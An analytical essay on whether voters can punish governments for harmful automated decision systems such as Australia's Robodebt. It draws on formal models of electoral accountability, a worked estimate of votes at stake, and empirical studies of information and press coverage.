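# Can Voters Hold Governments to Account for Their Use of AI?

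## How elections are supposed to discipline governments

Government agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets and which streets the police patrol. When such a system does harm, the most obvious remedy in a democracy is to vote the government out. Electoral accountability is the control voters have over officials through their power to remove them at the next election. It can work fully without a government losing office, as when a minister drops a doubtful system for fear of the voters.

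Elections alone seldom keep governments honest about the software they run, though this claim has to be tested against actual scandals. Few voters notice the systems, fewer can connect a harm to a particular politician, and voters must use the same vote to decide on taxes, hospitals and who should lead the country. Courts, auditors and inquiries usually act first, and voters punish the government late or not at all. A clear case of a government losing office over such a system would be strong evidence against this claim.

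### Punishment and selection

In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999) distinguish two views of what elections are for. On the mandate view, voters choose between programmes and the winner carries out its own. On the accountability view, voters judge results, and governments choose policies with that judgment in mind. Parties rarely campaign on the software they will install in welfare offices, so any control voters have over it has to come mostly through accountability.

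Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* defines one person as accountable to another if the first is understood to have a duty to act on the other's behalf, and the other has the power to reward or sanction the first for their performance. Voters have one such power, the vote, and theorists have two accounts of how it changes what governments do.

The older account is about punishment. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagines an officeholder who can profit from office by spending more than the public wants. Voters set a limit and remove anyone who exceeds it. The officeholder then compares two streams of income: take the maximum now and lose the job, or stay within the limit and keep it. If the limit is too strict, taking everything and leaving pays better, so voters have to tolerate some abuse. In Barro's solution the yearly gain they must tolerate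 is

M(1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s)e^(−rT),

where M is the most the officeholder could extract in a year, T the length of a term, r the rate at which the officeholder discounts the future, s the official salary and w the pay available outside politics. Suppose that the two salaries are equal and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. With three-year terms voters must put up with about 14 per cent of the maximum; with five-year terms, about 22 per cent. In a politician's last term the threat is empty and the formula no longer applies. Barro's own verdict is that electoral control is "only partially effective", and he reaches it for voters who agree with one another and see everything the officeholder does.

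Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, takes away the second of those advantages. His officeholder learns how favourable circumstances are before deciding how much effort to make. Voters see only the product of effort and circumstances, so they cannot tell a lazy government from an unlucky one. The best they can do is set a standard and re-elect whoever meets it. If the standard is 0.3 and circumstances are 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an effort of 0.5 is enough. If circumstances are 0.3, the officeholder must make an effort of 1, and may prefer to do nothing and accept defeat. In Ferejohn's simplest worked case, the officeholder gives up in half of all terms. In a comment on the paper, Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected his solution by showing that voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time than with a constant one, but the basic mechanism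 still holds.

A second result of Ferejohn's matters more for government software. If each voter looks only at their own treatment, the incumbent needs to satisfy only a bare majority, and picks the voters who demand the least. Those left out lower their demands to be included, others respond by lowering theirs further, and eventually voters demand nothing and get nothing. Voters can avoid this only by agreeing to judge the government on how the whole country has fared, which Ferejohn, following earlier work, calls sociotropic voting. A faulty fraud detector typically harms a minority, often one that the government did not expect to vote for it anyway. Elections can punish the government for that harm only if people who have never claimed a benefit also hold it against the government.

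The other account is that elections let voters select better politicians. Ferejohn assumes that all politicians are alike, so replacing a government helps voters only by warning the next one. If politicians differ in competence or honesty, their record is also evidence of what they are like. Voters may remove a minister who ignored warnings about a debt-recovery program simply because that minister would probably ignore the next warning too, not to deter others. Selection can improve conduct even in a final term, when the threat of losing office has no force, because a scrupulous politician will still behave well. But unlike punishment, selection gives voters no reason to switch if they believe the opposition would have bought the same software and dismissed the same complaints.

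Manin, Przeworski and Stokes open their introduction to the volume with James Madison, who set out two aims in Federalist no. 57, first to find wise and virtuous rulers and then to take precautions "for keeping them virtuous".

### Retrospective voting, salience and bundling

Both accounts rest on retrospective voting, which means voting on the incumbent's past performance rather than on promises. A commuter votes retrospectively if she votes against the government because her trains have run late for three years, without reading what the opposition would do about them. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1966 that such voters make officeholders diligent even about events that nobody foresaw at the last election. Ferejohn cites Key's argument and Morris Fiorina's 1981 study of American elections as part of the evidence that voters respond to performance. Most of that evidence concerns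 the economy, and two features of elections give reason to doubt that voters respond in the same way to a faulty algorithm.

Issue salience is the weight an issue carries when people decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think about it. Many people dislike changing the clocks twice a year, but hardly any of them have ever chosen a party over it. In their discussion of campaign money, Przeworski and colleagues describe an American sugar subsidy that costs each person $5.75 a year and brings the industry $1.5 billion. Finding out about the subsidy costs a voter more than $5.75, so voters stay ignorant and the subsidy survives. Harm from government software usually falls heavily on a few people instead, but the majority has just as little reason to study it. But Przeworski and colleagues also note that the opposition gains by publicising such policies, and voters get that information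 free.

The other feature is bundling. A vote for a candidate covers that candidate's positions on every issue at once. A voter who strongly objects to the government's fraud software but prefers its hospital plan has only one ballot with which to express both views. Unbundling gives one issue its own vote, through a referendum or a separately elected office. One can estimate how large a grievance must be to outweigh the rest of the bundle.

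### Which systems count

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make or largely determine an official decision about a person. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, uses a slightly broader definition, which includes software that only guides an official through the facts or the law. It also notes that ADM is older than AI and raises the same concerns as AI about bias, error, transparency and accountability.

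*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI systems into five types according to what each allows officials, citizens and auditors to do.

| Type | How it works | Example | What blurs responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's ACCESS benefits platform | Policy disappears into code |
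| Glass-box | Rules come from data, and experts can read them | Allegheny County's child-welfare risk score | Model, data, designer and user share the decision |
| Black-box | Rules come from data, and nobody can usefully read them | Face recognition | Officials cannot reconstruct the reasoning |
| General-purpose | An outside firm trains a broad model, which an agency adapts | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of tips | Developer, platform and agency each control a part |
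| Agentic | The system takes a series of actions over time | Estonia's Bürokratt, at an early stage | No single moment of decision |

Most of the scandals old enough to have reached a general election come from the top of this table. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, ran on fixed rules. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but turned to business rules after government data scientists warned that the data might not be good enough. It is unclear whether a case like that is fair evidence about a language model in a benefits office.

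Robodebt is, on the whole, a fair test of whether voters can hold governments to account for AI, and it is an easy case for tracing blame. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were predictable from the outset. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show the error. If voters could not connect that harm to a minister, they are unlikely to do better when the logic is inside a supplier's model. The features that made the scheme hard to fight, such as the burden on claimants to disprove a debt and the lack of human review, are administrative choices that an agency can make with any kind of software.

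The inference from older cases is weaker in two places. First, Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. A success with a fixed-rule system, such as a court working out the formula, may therefore not carry over to an opaque one. Second, a scandal with "AI" in the headline might draw attention that a data-matching program never would, and a chatbot that millions of people use could wrong a much larger and more mixed group than a welfare debt does, so the older cases could understate the electoral threat.

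In October 2026 Australia's employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the penalties were first suspended more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to carry out social security policy.

### Five conditions for punishment at the polls

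The theory and the kind of harm these systems do together imply that voters will punish a government for misusing them only if five conditions hold.

1. Voters learn of it. Ferejohn's voters at least feel the results of what government does, but most people never meet a fraud detector. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is home to one of the most closely studied government algorithms in the world, the risk score in the table above. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 8 per cent of respondents reported being aware that public algorithms were in use.

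2. They trace it to a politician. Traceability is whether a voter can link a harm to a government action and that action to a named politician. Rules that put a human in charge of checking the software can make this harder. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to the front-line staff who operate the system. Leaders take credit for the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails.

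3. They weigh it heavily enough. The issue has to outrank whatever else ties a voter to the government, and it has to do so for enough voters to move a result. Australian analysts measure such movement as two-party swing, the change between two elections in a party's share of the vote once preferences are distributed between the two leading parties.

4. They have an alternative that differs on it. In Ferejohn's model a challenger disciplines the incumbent just by being available, and need not be any better. But his voters lose nothing by switching. Real voters give up the rest of the bundle when they change sides, and few will pay that price to install a party that would keep the system, or that built an earlier version of it.

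5. The election comes in time. Barro's formula shows control weakening as terms grow longer. A system can also do its damage and close between two elections, or the facts can emerge only after the responsible minister has retired.

Accountability that depends on five conditions fails easily. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 33% of the time. If each held 60% of the time, all five would do so about 8% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the conditions are not really independent, since one good newspaper investigation can reveal a harm, name the minister and make the story matter.

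Someone who trusts elections more could fairly reply that even a small chance of punishment might make ministers careful, because losing office is a heavy loss and they do not know in advance which mistake will become famous. When this deterrence works, there is no scandal to study. But it depends on ministers believing that voters will punish them, and if earlier governments have survived notorious failures without losing votes, ministers can conclude that the risk is small.

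### What a substitute can do

Fearon notes that courts and other elected officials, as well as voters, may act as principals, meaning people to whom a politician answers. Madison argued for such checks in Federalist no. 51, writing that a constitution must oblige the government "to control itself". A substitute mechanism is any means, other than a general election, of exposing, stopping, remedying or punishing government misuse of a system.

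Exposing, stopping, remedying and punishing misuse are different tasks. Exposing misuse means establishing publicly what the system did and who knew. Some bodies do this through routine inspections. Others wait for complaints from the people affected, an approach known as fire-alarm oversight, which works only if those people know that something has gone wrong and can make themselves heard. Stopping misuse means making the agency switch the system off or change it. Remedying it means repaying money, restoring a benefit or compensating for the damage. Punishing it means penalizing someone responsible, through the loss of their post, a fine or prosecution.

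*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, shows why it helps to keep the four apart. It sorts outcomes into categories that include restitution, compensation, abandonment of the system, technical repair and purely symbolic results. Officials' responses include denying responsibility, avoiding scrutiny and conceding slowly, so a campaign can win exposure and wait years for anything else. None of the outcome categories is for penalties on individuals, though the one for institutional change might include a few.

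Elections, by contrast, can punish a government, and a new government may stop the system, but they cannot establish what happened or refund anyone. Even an electorate that met all five conditions would need some other body to expose the harm before the vote and repair it afterwards.

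## How to estimate whether an issue can cost a government votes

A government loses votes over a grievance only when, for enough people, the grievance outweighs all their reasons for preferring that government. A rough calculation before an election can show how likely this is, using three numbers, one of which is usually a guess.

### Adding up the issues

Suppose that a voter compares the government with the opposition on each issue in turn. Let x be how far she prefers the government on an issue, from 10 (strongly for the government) to −10 (strongly against it). Let w be the weight the issue carries with her, which is its salience. If the weights add up to 1, her overall preference is

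V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

and she votes for the government if V is above zero.

Suppose a voter scores the government 3 points higher than the opposition on living costs, an issue she gives a weight of 0.5. She detests the software the government uses to look for benefit fraud and scores the opposition 10 points higher on it, but she gives that issue a weight of only 0.05. She sees no difference between the parties on anything else. Her total is 0.5 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so she votes for the government. If every voter were like her, the whole country would oppose the software, but the government would lose no votes over it.

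A poll on whether people approve of the software would find unanimous opposition and be useless for forecasting votes. She already dislikes the software as much as the scale allows, so campaigners gain nothing by trying to convince her that it is bad. She changes her vote only if the weight she gives the issue rises above 0.15, three times its current level. The score of 10 also depends on the opposition promising to scrap the system. If the opposition promised only to adjust it, the gap between the parties might be 2, and the weight would have to exceed 0.75, more than she gives to living costs.

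An issue that has little weight with voters can still cost a government votes by making it look less competent. Suppose the voter gives competence a weight of 0.3 and, after reading about a software scandal, comes to prefer the opposition on competence by 4. That takes another 1.2 off her total, which falls to −0.2, so she switches, even though she cares no more about algorithms than she did before.

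### Why rival parties may leave the issue alone

Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, give three reasons why even an ambitious opposition may not take up a policy that most voters want and neither party offers. In their model, citizens disagree about how much the state should spend and about whether to adopt a particular regulation, which a majority wants. The regulation could be, for example, a rule that an official must check software's output before an agency demands money from anyone. Two parties each put up one candidate with a position on both questions. Some people vote more or less at random, so the result is uncertain.

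Party members, who pick the candidates, are one obstacle. As long as they care enough about spending, each party's members choose someone who shares their views on both spending and the rule. If only one party's members want the rule, the country gets it only when that party wins, which depends on spending. If neither party's members want it, the country never gets it.

A determined minority can also block the rule. The proofs in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) depend on some voters being willing to change parties over an issue while others are not. In a made-up electorate of 100, left and right have 50 voters each, and on each side 35 want the rule and 15 oppose it. The 70 who want it care more about spending and will not change parties to get it, but the 30 who oppose it will change parties to stop it. If both candidates oppose the rule, the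 vote splits 50 to 50. If only the left-wing candidate supports it, the 15 opponents on the left switch to the right, nobody on the right switches, and the left loses 35 to 65. The right would lose in the same way, so both parties oppose a rule that 70 per cent of voters want.

An interest group that dislikes the rule can have the same effect by spending against any candidate who supports it. If its spending wins over enough of the people who vote at random, both parties do better by opposing the rule, and the majority again has no chance of getting its way.

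This failure comes from bundling, not ignorance, since everyone in the model knows what the candidates would do. Besley and Coate's remedy is to let citizens put the regulation to a separate vote. This improves the majority's chances without guaranteeing that it wins, because the interest group can spend money on that campaign too. In one of their results, both parties already support the regulation, and the initiative gives its opponents a second chance to defeat it. Prato and Strulovici (2010), in *Direct Democracy, Political Delegation, and Responsibility Substitution*, add that politicians may put less effort into avoiding mistakes if voters can easily correct them.

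The model only partly fits government software, because the people who feel most strongly about a faulty system are often its victims, who want the rule adopted. The same mechanism could work in their favour if they vote on the issue. One can try to count how many of them do, and how many votes the government stands to lose.

### How many votes are at stake

The share of the electorate that an issue can take from a government is roughly

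s × g × d

where s is the share of the electorate that cares about the issue, g is the share of those people who now back the government, and d is the share of these backers who would switch because of it. In terms of the voter's sum, s covers people for whom the issue has a large weight, g picks out those whose total is still above zero without it, and d those whom it would push below.

For Robodebt, s is the easiest number to estimate. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The electoral roll for the May 2019 federal election had about 16.4 million names, so s is about 2.6 per cent, or slightly less because some of those people were not on the roll.

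The other two numbers are assumptions. Just over half of Australian voters preferred the governing Coalition to Labor in 2019, but people who have claimed working-age benefits probably lean towards Labor, so I set g at 35 per cent. For d, I assume that a quarter of the Coalition supporters who received a debt notice turned against the government because of it. The product, 2.6% × 35% × 25%, is about 0.23 per cent of the electorate, or some 38,000 voters. Each of these votes goes to Labor, so the government's two-party share falls by 0.2 points and its lead by twice that.

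The result depends on the guesses, so it is worth changing them.

| Assumption | s | g | d | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.6% | 35% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Only one in ten switches | 2.6% | 35% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Half back the government, and half of these switch | 2.6% | 50% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Every affected supporter switches | 2.6% | 35% | 100% | 0.9 |
| One relative per person reacts just as strongly | 5.3% | 35% | 25% | 0.5 |
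| Two relatives per person, half back the government, half switch | 7.9% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

At the five Australian federal elections from 2013 to 2025, the national two-party swing was between 1.2 and 3.7 points. The estimate in the starting case is about a fifth of the smallest of these. Even if every affected Coalition supporter had deserted, the loss would have been less than the smallest swing. Only the estimate in the last row is comparable to an ordinary swing, and that estimate assumes each person with a debt has two relatives on the electoral roll who are equally angry and not already counted. Families overlap, and a relative who only hears about the letter is unlikely to care as much as the person who received it.

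A small loss can still matter in a close race. The Coalition won the 2016 election with 50.4 per cent of the two-party vote, so losing another 0.4 points would have erased its national lead. Debts are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the country. In an electorate with three times the average share of affected people, the starting case gives a loss of 0.7 points, which is enough to change the result only in a very marginal seat.

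The estimate could be badly wrong because of people who never received a letter. If a fifth of the electorate received no letter but mildly disapproves, 45 per cent of them back the government and one in fifty of those supporters switches, the government loses another 0.18 percentage points, nearly as much as it loses from the victims themselves. If one in ten switches, it loses 0.9 points. Ferejohn's argument about judging the government by the whole country's fortunes depends on these voters, and nobody can count them from an agency's records.

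But some voters will like the system. Suppose a tenth of the electorate wants tougher checks on benefits, and 40 per cent of that group backs the opposition. If one in fifty of those opposition supporters switches to the government, it gains 0.08 points, which reduces its net loss in the starting case to 0.15.

When repeating the exercise for another system, d needs the most care. It must count only people who would otherwise have voted for the government. Surveys often ask whether a scandal makes people less likely to vote for the government, but many who say yes were never going to vote for it. A better method is to compare the change in affected people's votes with the change among similar people who had no contact with the system. Where voting is voluntary, some angry voters will stay at home, and each of them reduces the government's lead by half as much as a voter who switches sides.

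### Small groups that do move policy

Losing a few tenths of a percentage point of the vote will rarely remove a government, but it might be enough to change a policy. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, argue that politicians pay attention to small groups of single-issue voters on policies that most people ignore.

In their model, most voters choose on public spending and have no view on an environmental measure. Two small groups, greens and browns, vote on that measure alone. Voters can only infer a politician's private opinion of the measure from what the politician does. In a first term, a politician who dislikes the measure will still adopt it if greens outnumber browns, the coming election is close enough for the extra votes to matter, and the dislike is not too strong. Greens then support the incumbent, who is more likely than an untried challenger to favour the measure.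 In a final term, the politician has no votes to gain and follows private opinion. The difference in policy between first and final terms should therefore be larger where the single-issue group is larger, and smaller where the incumbent is safe.

List and Sturm tested this on the governors of 48 American states from 1970 to 2000. Many states bar a governor from running again, usually after two terms, so they could compare governors who faced another election with those who did not. They measured policy by state spending per person on wildlife, parks, forests and other natural resources, which came to less than 2 per cent of state budgets. They estimated the strength of green voters from membership of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation, which ranged from 0.25 per cent of the population in Mississippi to just over 2 per cent in Vermont.

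In the eight states with the most members of environmental groups, governors who could not run again spent about 6 per cent less on the environment, measured against the national average. In the other states they spent about 4 per cent more. Where elections were close, they spent 20 per cent less in the green states and 9 per cent more in the rest. The differences disappeared for governors who had won the last election with roughly 65 to 70 per cent of the vote. This pattern is hard to explain if elections don't affect minor policies, and it is the best evidence against the conclusion that 0.2 points is too little to matter.

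People with Robodebt debts made up a larger share of the electorate than members of environmental groups did in Vermont, but that doesn't show they had as much influence. People who join the Sierra Club have chosen the issue, receive news about it and can find one another. Someone with a debt notice may think it is a personal mistake and tell nobody. Membership is also only a proxy for the number of people who vote on the environment, which may be several times larger. The cost to the government matters too. Moving a few dollars per person into parks is cheap, while a government that has already budgeted for the expected debt repayments has to find the money elsewhere if it gives them up.

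Outside the eight green states, governors who wanted to be re-elected spent less on the environment than governors who were leaving. In the model, the incentive depends on the difference in size between the two opposing groups of voters and favors the larger one. If people who want a crackdown on welfare fraud outnumber people who will vote against a faulty debt program, electoral pressure makes the program harsher and may lead the government to keep it running.

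The Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Elections Affect Policy Outcomes?* (2020) estimates that the chance of re-election improves governors' policy outcomes by 4.9 per cent. Giving voters better information about how hard the governor is trying would raise their welfare by at most another 0.5 per cent. Both figures are averages over everything a governor does, so voters could have strong control over how governors handle the economy and hardly any over how they run a benefits office.

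### Opinions that voters do not hold yet

All of these calculations start from voters who already care about the issue. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of the US Congress consider the people who follow an issue and also the much larger number who would have a view if someone drew their attention to it. In his account, members estimate how strongly those people would react and how likely a rival or a reporter is to alert them. They may then drop a proposal that nobody outside Congress has heard of, because they can imagine the advertisement an opponent would make about it.

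To include the risk of a scandal in the estimate, one can multiply the share of the vote the government would lose after a scandal by the chance of a scandal. Suppose a system could lose the government 2 points if it became notorious, and the chance of this is one in ten. The expected loss is 0.2 points, the same as in the starting case for Robodebt, but a government can usually survive losing 0.2 points and often cannot survive losing 2. If Arnold is right, low salience today does not prove that elections have no effect.

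His argument requires politicians to be reasonably good at predicting what the public will think. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion*, tested something close to this. They surveyed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The politicians estimated how many citizens, and how many of their own party's voters, supported proposals such as banning the most polluting cars from cities. The study compared these estimates with surveys of citizens on the same proposals. Politicians also estimated how important each issue was to voters, and citizens rated how important it was to them.

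Politicians estimated public opinion better on issues they believed voters cared about, but not consistently better on issues voters did care about. Butler and colleagues suggest that politicians learn what people think when they expect to answer for the issue. They also cite earlier work in which politicians were no better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and often thought the public more right-wing than it was. However, they cite an older study in which Iowa legislators predicted referendum results better on questions with higher turnout, though it covered only four questions.

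This makes Arnold's mechanism less reliable for government software. A minister who assumes that no one cares about a debt-matching program has little reason to find out what people would think of it. If the minister also overestimates public support for a tough line on welfare, they will underestimate how badly people would react. Butler and colleagues chose topical proposals that people could understand without extra information, and asked about current opinion. Predicting how voters would react to a technical system after a scandal is surely harder.

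Arnold's argument still holds in a weaker form. Politicians can be careful without an accurate forecast if they vividly remember somebody else's disaster. The argument should therefore apply better to a system that resembles one from a past scandal than to a new kind of system.

### Who decides while voters are looking elsewhere

When voters pay no attention to an issue and politicians don't expect them to start, others still shape the policy. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the public was not interested, whichever party was in government. He calls this "quiet politics".

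A politician who spends months learning takeover law gets no votes for it, so politicians depend on managers, who already know the subject. Journalists have the same problem and tend to rely on the same experts. Managers offer their knowledge through lobbying and by sitting on the informal committees that draft the rules. Their advantage shrinks once an issue becomes salient, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business, reporters find the story worth the effort, and expertise matters less than a position voters can understand. Executive pay, which readily angers people, was much harder for managers to control than takeover law.

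*Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion from the side of the voters. If politicians appoint the regulator, regulation becomes one of several issues that voters must judge with a single vote, and it is not salient for most people. Politicians seeking re-election therefore have reason to please the industry, which will remember a concession that voters won't punish. This incentive exists even if politicians take no bribes and have no sympathy for the industry. The paper contrasts this system with one in which regulators are elected.

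Government software has many of the features that lead to quiet politics. Few people outside the agency and its supplier understand the system, the contract may keep its details confidential, and the agency often needs the supplier's help to answer questions about errors. Those with a strong interest in keeping the system are the supplier, which wants its contract renewed, and the officials who promised the savings. A claimants' organisation can argue that a decision was unfair, but may have no way of showing what the software did.

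Culpepper's account is most convincing for a risk score or face-recognition system that an agency buys from a firm with lobbyists. It fits Robodebt less well, because ministers and officials wanted savings from welfare and ran the scheme themselves. Low salience made it politically easier for them to ignore complaints, but the policy served the government's own interest and had not been captured by an outside industry.

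When most voters are indifferent, organised experts win in Culpepper's account, whereas in List and Sturm's a few committed voters can win, at least in a close election. Both can be true, because politicians notice a group's votes only once it is organised, as environmentalists were. A practical test for a particular system is therefore whether the people it harms have a union, charity or other body that can tell ministers how many votes they represent. If they do, even 0.2 points can be a useful threat in a close election. If they do not, the government is likely to hear mainly from the supplier and its own budget officials, and will not consider the votes it might lose.

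## How to check whether voters can see a harm and trace it to a politician

The Robodebt estimate assumed that a quarter of the Coalition supporters who received a debt notice turned against the government because of it. To do that, they had to know that the notice was wrong and that the government caused the error, rather than a clerk or their own poor record-keeping. If only half of them knew both things, half of that group must have switched to make up the quarter, and if only a quarter knew, all of them must have switched.

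### From a faulty decision to a vote

Suppose a woman receives a letter demanding that she repay $2,000 in benefits she doesn't owe. Before she can hold the error against a minister, she has to notice it, learn that software made it, learn that it happened to others, and connect it to someone she can vote against.

A claimant can spot an error about her earnings if she still has her payslips. If the agency is asking about a job she left five years ago, the employer may have closed, and she may decide that the agency is probably right. Other errors are harder to see. If a program wrongly ranks her application for home care below a neighbour's, she notices only a longer wait, which a tight budget could also cause. People whom the software overpays have no reason to complain.

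A voter who finds a wrong figure in a letter from a public agency may never hear that a program produced it. Companies write most of the algorithms that American public bodies use, because agencies lack the money to hire senior software engineers, according to Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Intellectual property law lets these companies keep their data and methods secret. At least four states have used one firm's COMPAS software to score criminal defendants, and at least 20 American police forces have used PredPol to decide where to send patrols.

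She could blame the government without knowing about the software, as people did when clerks lost their files. But knowing about it would help her judge how many others the mistake may affect. A faulty rule in a program repeats the mistake for everyone with the same facts, while a clerk's slip may affect only her.

People harmed by a government's use of AI often struggle to find others harmed in the same way. Workers who lose their jobs when a factory closes can easily see who else lost theirs. But if an agency wrongly tells 400 people that they owe it money, each of them gets the notice at home, and few want to tell colleagues that the government suspects them of cheating on benefits. Only the agency knows how many people it has sent notices to. Other harms can't be seen in any single case. If a fraud model selects immigrants for investigation twice as often as other people with the same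 records, each investigation may look reasonable, and only someone who can compare thousands of cases will see the pattern.

She then has to work out which politician to blame. A minister may have set the savings target, a department head approved the design, a supplier written the code and a caseworker signed the letter. By the time the system fails, the other party may be in power. Many voters are also unsure which officeholders control what. Bryan Caplan and three co-authors concluded, in a working paper excerpted by Econlib, that Americans' beliefs about this are biased in some important ways.

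Hardly anyone will work all this out alone. Most will learn it from a reporter, a charity, a court case or an opposition politician, and the same news reaches people who never received a letter. Whether elections can punish the harm therefore depends largely on what voters do when someone tells them the facts.

### What happens when voters get the facts

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to pick towns by lottery and send auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, and the government posted a summary of their findings online and gave it to the media. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 mayors eligible for re-election and compared those whose towns were audited before the October 2004 elections with those whose towns were audited afterwards. They counted rigged purchasing, diverted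 money and inflated invoices as corruption. Because they had audit reports for both groups, they could compare mayors with equally bad records, only some of whom faced voters who might have heard the findings.

On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. Ferraz and Finan saw an effect once they accounted for the auditors' findings. Two violations lowered the chance by 7 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 14. In towns with one local radio station, two violations lowered it by 11 points. In towns with local radio where the auditors found no corruption, it was 17 points higher. Voters seem to have assumed that mayors were somewhat corrupt and to have punished only those who were worse than expected.

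The mayor of the small city of Viçosa lost by 200 votes to a rival who had shown the audit findings on a large screen in the city centre. The auditors had found the wrongdoing and tied it to one named person, and the rival had a strong incentive to publicise it.

Regular news coverage can affect politicians even without a scandal. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used the fact that newspaper markets seldom match the borders of American congressional districts. A paper writes more about a representative when more of its readers live in that representative's district. Where coverage was thin because of this mismatch, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name, and representatives did less for their constituents, such as testifying less often at congressional hearings.

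*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers 2025) applies the same method to American state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. State politics is closer to the case of government software, since few voters follow it. In one Wisconsin senate district, most people who buy a paper read the Eau Claire *Leader-Telegram*, which sells about half its copies there. In the district next door, most read a paper from St. Paul, Minnesota. Legislators with better coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of their district's median voter. Coverage also increased sitting legislators' advantage at elections, so it seems to make politicians work harder without making them easier to remove. Voters in a county that buys a risk score and has no newspaper of its own are in a much worse position than voters whose national government has a press gallery.

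The strongest evidence against relying on information comes from Metaketa, a set of coordinated experiments. Seven research teams planned trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda, and all but the Indian team completed theirs. In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about the incumbent's record, such as irregular spending or poor attendance in parliament. Most teams had already asked voters what they believed about the incumbent, so they could tell whether the facts were good or bad news to each person.

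Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, pooled about 24,000 observations. Bad news raised support for the incumbent by 0.4 points and good news raised it by 0.6, but neither effect differs significantly from zero. Bad news had a significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6 per cent of the 18,886 versions of the analysis they ran. The information had not changed what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort, so they had no new reason to vote differently. A review by the IGC (2019) describes a similar failure in Uganda, where researchers published scorecards on members of parliament for five years. Areas that received them did not re-elect better performers.

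These trials do not rule out small effects. They could reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more, and their results are compatible with bad news reducing an incumbent's vote by up to 2.8 points. That range includes the highest estimate of the votes at stake over Robodebt, which was 2.0 points.

### Why the Brazilian audits mattered and the leaflets did not

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Ferraz and Finan also found no average effect. The effect they found depended on how bad the audit findings were. But the Metaketa teams found that information did not have more effect when it was further from what voters believed, so surprise alone cannot explain the difference.

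The way the news arrived probably matters more. In one Metaketa trial in Brazil, researchers privately told voters whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts, which is close to what the federal audits revealed. This had no clear effect. In 2004 whole towns could hear about the audits on the radio, people could assume that their neighbours had heard too, and opponents could campaign on the findings. Three Metaketa teams also gave out information in public. Good news then had a large effect, though mostly because of one trial, and bad news still had none. The explanation is therefore plausible but not settled.

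The Brazilian estimate may also be too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which is why the Metaketa teams committed to publishing whatever they found. The two projects also measured different things, since Ferraz and Finan used official election results, while Dunning and colleagues relied mainly on what people said in surveys after the vote.

People campaigning against a government algorithm will probably change few votes with leaflets explaining how it works. They have a better chance with a finding that names a politician, is worse than people expected and gives an opponent something to repeat in public.

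### Why preventing a disaster earns few votes

A government can pay to test a system thoroughly before using it, or use it now and repay people if it fails. The best evidence about which choice voters reward comes from floods and storms. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 points in a county, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. The study did not detect any votes gained from spending on preparedness, such as flood control, even though it estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million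 on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness projects. Voters ignored them even when the same president started and finished them, so the delay before anyone benefits is probably not the main reason. Whether spending won votes depended on who received it, since voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris.

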